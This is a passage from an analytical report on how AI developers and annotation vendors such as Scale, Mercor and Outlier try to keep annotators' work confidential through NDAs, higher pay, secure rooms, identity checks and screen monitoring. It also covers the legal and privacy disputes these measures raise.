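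None of these laws stops the developer from dropping the vendor, as Meta dropped Sama. Even Grassley's bill defines an employer as whoever pays the worker, which would usually be the vendor. A developer can also move the work to another country. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that Meta moved its African content moderation to Ghana after moderators sued in Kenya.

### Whom an NDA deters

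NDAs have legitimate uses. Someone who reads strangers' medical questions should have a duty to keep them private, and a red-teamer shouldn't be free to publish an attack that still works. A developer also needs some agreement of this kind if it wants a court to treat its guidelines as trade secrets.

NDAs are harder to enforce against annotators abroad. Claru's annotators agree that any dispute will go to the courts of Santa Clara County, California. If Claru won a judgment there against an annotator in Nairobi, it would still need a Kenyan court to enforce the judgment, and the legal fees would probably exceed what the annotator could pay. When Scale sued over copied files, the defendant was a former manager who had moved to a competitor. Closing an annotator's account costs a vendor much less than suing and works in any country.

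The threat is also greater for annotators who complain publicly than for those who secretly sell material. Suppose a breach costs an annotator $5,000 in lost work and legal fees, and the vendor can trace 2 percent of secret sales. Someone who secretly sells 20 rubrics then has an expected cost of $100, far less than the $1,400 the rubrics might be worth to a competitor in the hypothetical valuation above. Someone who complains publicly under their own name is certain to be identified and risks the full $5,000. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is real, because people with complaints often have to give their names to be believed, while thieves hide theirs.

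Strict NDAs may discourage lawful complaints more than they discourage selling confidential information to competitors. They also do nothing about careless vendors or hackers, who caused the largest known exposures. But a clear promise of confidentiality probably stops some people from sharing tasks carelessly.

### What narrower wording would change

Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee want NDAs to cover proprietary data and leave working conditions alone. HumanSignal's terms are already part of the way there. A vendor could go further by listing what is secret, such as users' data, tasks, model outputs, guidelines and unreleased products, and then stating that workers may:

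- discuss their own pay, hours, training and health with anyone;
- report a suspected violation of law to a regulator or lawmaker in any country, without warning the company;
- talk in confidence to a lawyer, doctor, therapist or union;
- keep a copy of the agreement, in a language they read well.

The time limits could differ too. A flat five years is too short for users' private details, which deserve protection for as long as the users are alive, and longer than necessary for most guidelines, which would be out of date after a year or two.

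This wording would remove the contract claim against all three workers for what they told the regulator. It would also help people like the labeller who couldn't talk to his family. He seems to have wanted to describe how the work affected him and to have had no interest in revealing anybody's data. The reporter is a harder case, because the fact that names were visible in users' chats is both information about the project and a possible violation of law. A vendor could borrow the European rule and let workers go public if a regulator has done nothing for three months.

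Some boundaries would stay unclear. The time allowed per answer is a working condition, but a competitor could also learn something from it about how the developer runs its reviews. The two sides would still dispute whether workers may disclose the client's name, though letting workers give it to officials but not publish it would partly satisfy both.

Only a law against retaliation, not better wording in a nondisclosure agreement, can stop a vendor from quietly giving a freelancer no more tasks. Even with such a law, the freelancer would still have to prove why the work stopped. Vendors could make that easier to prove by recording a reason whenever they close an account and letting the worker appeal to someone outside the project.

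## Low-paid crowdworkers, credentialed experts and the price of confidentiality

A developer that can't count on an NDA to keep annotators quiet could pay them enough that they would hate to lose the job. Developers already pay some annotators many times the old rates, though mainly to get better work. It is much less clear that higher pay also prevents leaks, because the best-paid annotators see the most valuable material and understand it best.

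### From crowdworkers to experts

Before chatbots, many companies and researchers bought annotation on Mechanical Turk, where they knew a worker only by an account number. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Colleagues Demand Answers from AI Companies* puts the median worker's pay there at an estimated $1.77 an hour. Remotasks and similar platforms took the work to low-wage countries such as Kenya and Venezuela. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes the workforce on most of these platforms as a constantly shifting network of pieceworkers.

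Low-paid crowdworkers could compare chatbot answers well when the models were poor, because one answer often missed the point or made no sense. Now both answers usually read well, and it may take an expert to see which is right. Suppose two answers both warn against taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets but name different tablets as the most dangerous to combine with it. A pharmacist might pick the correct answer 90 percent of the time, while someone with no training would be guessing.

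If all the raters are pharmacists, the usual reward model formula puts the correct answer 2.2 points ahead. If only one in five is a pharmacist and the rest guess, raters choose the correct answer in 58 percent of comparisons and its lead shrinks to 0.3 points. Untrained raters can also do worse than chance if they prefer whichever answer sounds more confident. When that answer is wrong, training pushes the model towards the mistake.

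Felicis, an investor in Mercor, says high-volume labelling has been yielding diminishing returns for some time as models improve. Felicis profits if developers believe this, but the experience of the linguist who struggled to find questions that GPT-5 couldn't answer also supports the claim. Contrary Research says ordinary recruiting firms take months to find specialists, while older labelling companies such as Appen can supply many workers but not the expertise.

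Mercor got into the business by recruiting more than 1,000 engineers for Scale AI. According to Felicis, the engineers complained about missed pay and a badly managed platform, so Mercor's founders began dealing directly with the AI companies. Surge, Turing and Handshake now compete with Mercor to supply physicians, lawyers, programmers and other professionals.

| Workers | Reported pay |
|---|---|
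| Mechanical Turk, median (estimate cited by senators in 2023) | $1.77 an hour |
| Sama's staff in Kenya labelling text for OpenAI's safety filter | Less than $2 an hour |
| American data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, median | $15 an hour |
| Reviewers on OpenAI's Project Lily, 2026 | More than $50 an hour |
| Mercor's contractors, 2026, average | About $133 a day |

The last figure comes from dividing Mercor's $4 million a day among its 30,000 contractors. It equals less than three hours' pay at Project Lily's rate, so many of Mercor's experts are probably fitting the work around another job.

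### How much of the work is still badly paid

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of annotation that remains low-paid, but it is large. Felicis, which has an incentive to stress the rise of experts, still calls volume labelling a big part of the market. GIZ (2026), the German government's development agency, counts millions of data workers, disproportionately in poorer countries. Even if "millions" means only two million, Mercor's 30,000 contractors would be 1.5 percent of them. Experts' share of the money must be far higher, since one person at $50 an hour costs as much as 25 people at $2.

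GIZ includes content moderators and transcribers in its count, many of whom never see an unreleased chatbot. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), which researchers wrote with a moderators' union, found moderation work in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. SOMO cites a report that Scale's workers in the Philippines earned less than the minimum wage for labelling data for Google's self-driving cars. A rival chatbot developer would learn very little from leaks of such work. But low-paid workers also labelled the footage from Meta's glasses, and hiring better-paid experts to write rubrics does not protect the people whose bedrooms appear in such recordings.

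A degree doesn't guarantee good pay either. In *Human Capital*, Kinyua (2026) says of young Kenyans, "We all have university degrees." She thinks technology companies treat them as cheap, high-quality labour. Carrer (2026) writes in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* that most of the Outlier workers in Europe interviewed for a recent French report had degrees, yet they averaged about €1,200 a month, 30 percent below the local cost of living.

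Outlier's recruiting campaigns had promised up to $30 or $40 an hour. But even at €30 an hour, someone who works 40 hours in a month earns €1,200. Outlier releases tasks in batches, several workers try to claim the same ones, and it doesn't pay them for time spent waiting. Workers also told the researchers that a task usually had a limit of about 20 minutes and their pay halved if they went over it. A high hourly rate is therefore a poor guide to how much someone would lose by being removed from the platform.

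### What an expert has to lose

One reason to trust experts is that the vendor knows who they are. A radiologist has a licence, a hospital and colleagues, and a lawyer who breaks a promise of confidentiality may have to answer to a bar association as well as the vendor. Professionals in rich countries are also more worth suing. Claru would struggle to collect anything from an annotator in Nairobi, but a court could garnish the salary of a programmer in California. There are only a few large vendors, so an expert known for leaking could lose more than one contract.

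Higher pay strengthens this argument, but only for as long as the worker expects it to continue. Someone who thinks purely about money will turn down an offer for confidential material if:

q × s × T > G

Here *q* is the chance that the vendor traces the leak, *s* is how much more the job pays each week than the worker's next best option, *T* is the number of weeks the worker expects the job to last, and *G* is the offer.

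Suppose an accountant earns $400 a week more from annotation than she could elsewhere, and thinks the vendor would trace one leak in ten. Someone offers her $1,400 for 20 rubrics. If she expects another 50 weeks of work, selling them has an expected cost of $2,000, so she refuses. If she expects the project to end in three weeks, the expected cost is only $120, well below the offer. With a 2 percent chance of getting caught, the expected cost would be just $400 even if she had 50 weeks of work left.

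Most people who fine-tune data for AI can lose the work from one day to the next, according to The Star's *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (2025). Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied Outlier for two years, told Reuters, "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). An accountant paid $100 an hour will feel little loyalty to a vendor that closes her account without warning. She may also have a grievance, and she will still remember the rubrics after she loses access.

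The formula leaves out conscience, which can prevent leaks or cause them. Many people would refuse the $1,400 without calculating anything, while others will disclose something for free because they think users are being misled. Project Lily paid well, but its documents still reached Cox.

### What an expert can give away

Someone who labels shoes in photographs can leak the photographs and the labeling manual. An accountant who has written 50 rubrics about tax can tell a competitor in a half-hour phone call which kinds of questions the model gets wrong and what finally made the graders agree. She doesn't have to copy a file, so no access log or screen recording will show the leak.

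A contractor who takes a similar project for another developer the next month will use what she learned on the last one, and she may not think of this as a leak. The new client is paying for that kind of experience. The contractors who told Business Insider about Meta's chatbot projects had also worked for other Silicon Valley companies.

This overlap is hard to avoid in specialised fields. If 300 radiologists are willing to do such work and three developers each want 150 of them, at least 75 must be working for more than one developer. A developer could pay for exclusivity, but the payment would have to cover the income that each radiologist gives up elsewhere. Anonymous crowdworkers also moved between clients, but they had less information to take with them.

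### Other employers' secrets

Experts also bring knowledge that belongs to someone else. Developers want agents that can do office work, and the most realistic training material is work people have already done. When OpenAI and Handshake asked contractors for files from their jobs, a company presentation specified that they wanted the actual files rather than summaries, according to Storyboard18.

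Outlook Business reports that OpenAI gave contractors a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help them remove private and proprietary details. Legal experts cited by Storyboard18 see a considerable intellectual property risk in relying on contractors to recognise what is confidential. A former consultant may delete the client's name from a spreadsheet but leave in the pricing formula, which the consulting firm would want to keep secret. If 1,000 contractors each uploaded ten files and missed something confidential in 2 percent of them, the developer would have 200 files containing other companies' secrets and would not know which ones.

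Asking professionals for files from past jobs also creates a selection problem. The most careful will check their old employment contracts, see that the files aren't theirs and decline. Those who remain are more willing to sell an employer's documents, and the developer then trusts them with its own documents.

In *Your enterprise data can advance frontier AI*, Mercor offers to pay companies for their messages, documents, sales records and code, and to anonymise them before AI labs receive them. This is a cleaner way to get such material because the owner of the files has agreed, though the employees who wrote the messages and the customers they wrote about may not have. A company's complete records would also be much more damaging to lose than one consultant's spreadsheet. Still, a developer that wants real office work would do better to ask the company that owns it.

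### Rented accounts

Knowing an expert's identity protects a project only if that person does the work. AlgorithmWatch found a busy trade in Outlier accounts, which exists because pay depends on where the account holder lives. A seller asked its reporters for $70 for a European account that supposedly earned $35 an hour. They paid that and another $30 he asked for, but he then demanded $50 more and they never got the account. An Indian account cost only $25, but few people wanted one because the pay was so low.

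Some of the market is plainly a scam, and its size is unknown. One man claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day. Another said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Workers get around location checks with residential proxies, which route their connection through an ordinary home in the right country and are harder to detect than a VPN.

Others rent out accounts they opened legitimately. The reporters posed as an account owner offering a worker 40 percent of the earnings, and six Kenyans discussed the job with them. One said the offer wasn't bad, although the Canadian whose account he was using gave him half. Another proved his experience by sending the supposed owner, a stranger to him, images from an Italian account that showed confidential dates and project names from his last job.

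Raising pay can make account renting worse. If an account earns $35 an hour and the person renting it keeps 40 percent, that person gets $14 and the owner gets $21 without working. If the vendor adds $10 an hour for European accounts only, the owner's share rises to $27. The owner then has more reason to rent out the account, and the vendor knows no more than before about who is reading its client's tasks. Paying the same rate in every country would remove most of the motive for renting, but also the savings that lead vendors to hire in low-wage countries.

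AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who sign up are the people who do the work, and whether the trade could let malicious outsiders reach sensitive material. Outlier didn't answer directly. It said everyone passes identity verification before getting access, and that it also uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud.

### Secure rooms, company laptops and guaranteed hours

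The strictest way to control who sees a task is to have workers do it in a guarded room, without phones, on computers that can't send files anywhere. Sama partly did this in Nairobi, where workers came to an office and checked in with a biometric scan. Workers in a guarded room can't post screenshots to Discord groups, and someone who rents a worker's account can't use it without getting into the room. This works for a steady job that many people in one city can do, but not for a project that needs 40 radiologists for two hours a week each, when most of them live elsewhere and already have hospital jobs.

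A guarded room also does not stop workers from describing what they remember. Sama's workers told two newspapers about the footage from Meta's glasses without, as far as anyone knows, taking any clips out of the building.

A company laptop is a compromise for people who work at home. The vendor can block personal chatbots, file transfers and unknown software on it, but workers can still photograph the screen with a phone. The cost per hour depends almost entirely on how long the worker stays. If a laptop costs $1,000 to buy, set up and ship, that is $1 an hour for someone who works 1,000 hours and $50 an hour for someone who works 20. If the workforce changes every few weeks, the vendor would spend more on shipping laptops than on paying some of the annotators.

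Guaranteed hours would give workers a reason to protect the job, and the vendor would have fewer people to check. But orders from developers vary. If a vendor guarantees 30 hours a week at $50 and has useful work for only 20, each useful hour costs $75. Better work may offset some of the extra $25, since people who stay learn the guidelines and need less correction. A vendor could reserve such jobs for its most sensitive projects, such as attacking the safeguards of an unreleased model, and leave the rest of the workforce as it is.

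These prices are all hypothetical, but they explain why vendors tend to prefer software that monitors workers on their own computers, which costs little to extend to one more worker.

### Face scans and screen images

A vendor can catch a borrowed account by rechecking the worker's face partway through a project or by noticing a change in how the worker types. Scale's monitoring of Outlier's workers has led to five GDPR complaints, which the privacy group noyb filed on October 27, 2026, with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, according to Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*. Noyb accuses Scale of following workers with advertising and analytics trackers, requiring repeated face checks by the company Persona, and ignoring workers' requests for copies of their own data.

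Scale called the claims unfounded and said that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by early November.

The complaints grew out of *Surveillance at Scale*, a report that the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works published on October 15. According to Carrer, it is based on 35 interviews and a technical analysis that identified 16 tracking programs. *Zuckerbergs gullgutt overvåker europeiske IT-arbeidere* (Bech-Nielsen, 2026) reports that these recorded screen activity and mouse movements, among other things. The complaints cite up to 19 trackers. Bot Mutiny, relaying Reuters, says the trackers logged keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and that the researchers could turn the resulting file into a video of a whole work session.

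In *AI Workers' rights litigation*, an account of the project at an earlier stage, Le Bonniec and Casilli describe lawsuits as its intended final step. The interviews therefore warrant some caution, since the team was looking for grievances and 35 people can't represent 900,000. The technical findings are easier to trust because another researcher with an Outlier account could check them by recording what the browser sends.

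By the time of that account, the team had also collected more than 50 of Outlier's internal training documents. Workers presumably supplied many of them despite this monitoring.

The trackers may themselves leak confidential information. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that noyb alleges the trackers sent identifiers and page details to services such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook while people worked. Carrer adds that the researchers found data going to AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" asks Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb. She is concerned about the workers, but Scale's clients might ask the same question. If a page's address contained a project's codename, a tracking company could count how many people worked on the project each day and notice a sudden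 increase. No published evidence shows that anyone has used the data this way.

Outlier's screen monitoring is a separate tool, and Scale is fairly open about it. According to Popular AI's summary of an August notice, Scale says some projects capture an image of the worker's screen about once a minute and sometimes record video. An image can include other tabs, private notifications and information about third parties. Scale says the tool can't use the webcam or microphone, and that workers switch it on themselves.

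Capturing one image of a worker's screen each minute is more likely to detect repeated chatbot use than a single visit. If a worker opens a personal chatbot for 20 seconds, the chance that an image shows it is about one in three. After ten such visits at random moments, the chance that at least one image shows the chatbot is about 98 percent. By then the chatbot company has the text of ten tasks, but the vendor can still prevent further disclosures.

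Monitoring creates a large new collection of confidential images. If 1,000 people each work 20 monitored hours a week, the tool produces 1.2 million images weekly. These could be stolen, as screenshots allegedly were from Mercor. Scale says it deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it needs them for an investigation, and keeps video for up to 90 days, with some exceptions. With a seven-day limit, a thief who copied the images on one day would get a week's worth instead of a year's worth, which would be more than 60 million.

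Scale's privacy policy for Outlier allows it to keep identity documents and face measurements for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the company, which is harder to justify. A vendor that needs to check whether the same person is still doing the work must keep a reference to compare new scans with during the project. It could delete that reference when the project ends and keep only a note that the check succeeded, though it would lose some ability to recognise a banned worker who returns under a new name.

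Workers have little real choice about these practices. Scale told reporters that contributors agree to them, but in its screen-monitoring notice it says it relies on its own "legitimate interests", not their consent, as the legal basis. Under the GDPR, it has to weigh those interests against the workers' rights. Workers may refuse the monitoring and stay on Outlier, but they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

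### When higher pay would be worth it

Suppose a project needs a million hours of work from 1,000 annotators, and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking something serious, which gives the 63 percent chance of at least one leak. Paying everyone $10 more an hour costs $10 million. If the raise cuts the chance of a leak to 10 percent, it pays for itself when the leak would cost the developer more than:

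$10 million / (0.63 − 0.10) ≈ $19 million

A raise of $10 an hour would have to make each of the same 1,000 people about 89 percent less likely to leak to cut the chance of a leak from 63 to 10 percent. That is a lot to expect from the raise, so the table also shows the chance of a leak if the effect is smaller.

| Chance of a leak after the raise | Required fall in each worker's chance of leaking | Loss at which the raise breaks even |
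|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | $77 million |
| 30% | 64% | $30 million |
| 10% | 89% | $19 million |

The developer could also reach a risk of roughly 10 percent by using 100 people instead of 1,000, even if each one were no more trustworthy. But each would have to work 10,000 hours, or about five years full-time, which is too long for a developer that wants the data this quarter. Someone who stays for five years also has more opportunities to leak than someone who stays for six months, so the risk would probably be higher than 10 percent.

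Few ordinary leaks by annotators seem likely to cost $19 million, so for a typical project secrecy alone doesn't justify the raise. In the hypothetical valuation, a fresh archive of 10,000 rubrics was worth about $710,000 to a competitor, and most guidelines are worth much less. The owner's loss can exceed the competitor's gain, for instance when a leak ruins a private test or reveals a product months early. A working attack on a model's safeguards could do more harm than any of these, and most of that harm would fall on people other than the developer.

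Better work might justify the higher pay. If the extra $10 an hour attracts people whose answers need less checking, and this saves $8 million, confidentiality has to justify only the remaining $2 million, and the break-even loss falls to about $3.8 million. Most developers who pay more probably do so for better work, with confidentiality as an added benefit.

The same money could also go to the vendor's security, since higher pay for annotators would not have made Scale's public documents private or kept the intruders out of Mercor. For $10 million, a vendor could employ 40 engineers for a year at $250,000 each, which should be more than enough to limit each project's files to the people assigned to it and replace stolen passwords promptly.

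### Measuring whether better-paid workers leak less

The public cases can't be used to compare leak rates by pay or status. Poorly paid labellers in Venezuela shared the Roomba pictures, well-paid reviewers disclosed Project Lily, and Scale accuses a former manager of taking its strategy documents. Calculating leak rates would require knowing how many people in each group had access and how many leaked undetected. The Mechanical Turk experiments with the credit card did measure a rate, but only for crowdworkers.

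A vendor could test whether higher pay reduces leaks by raising pay for a randomly chosen half of its workers and comparing the two halves. But if only one worker in a thousand causes a serious leak, the vendor would need about 47,000 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting even a 50% drop. The total of about 94,000 is more than three times Mercor's active workforce.

Carelessness is common enough to measure. Surveys on Prolific suggest that 9 percent of workers might paste tasks into a personal chatbot. If that is right, a trial with about 480 people in each group could detect a drop to 4.5 percent. The vendor could offer one group the higher rate, another guaranteed hours at the old rate, and a third an approved chatbot. A trial of that size would show developers whether $10 an hour reduces carelessness more than guaranteed hours or an approved chatbot, but it would not reveal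 who might sell an archive to a competitor.
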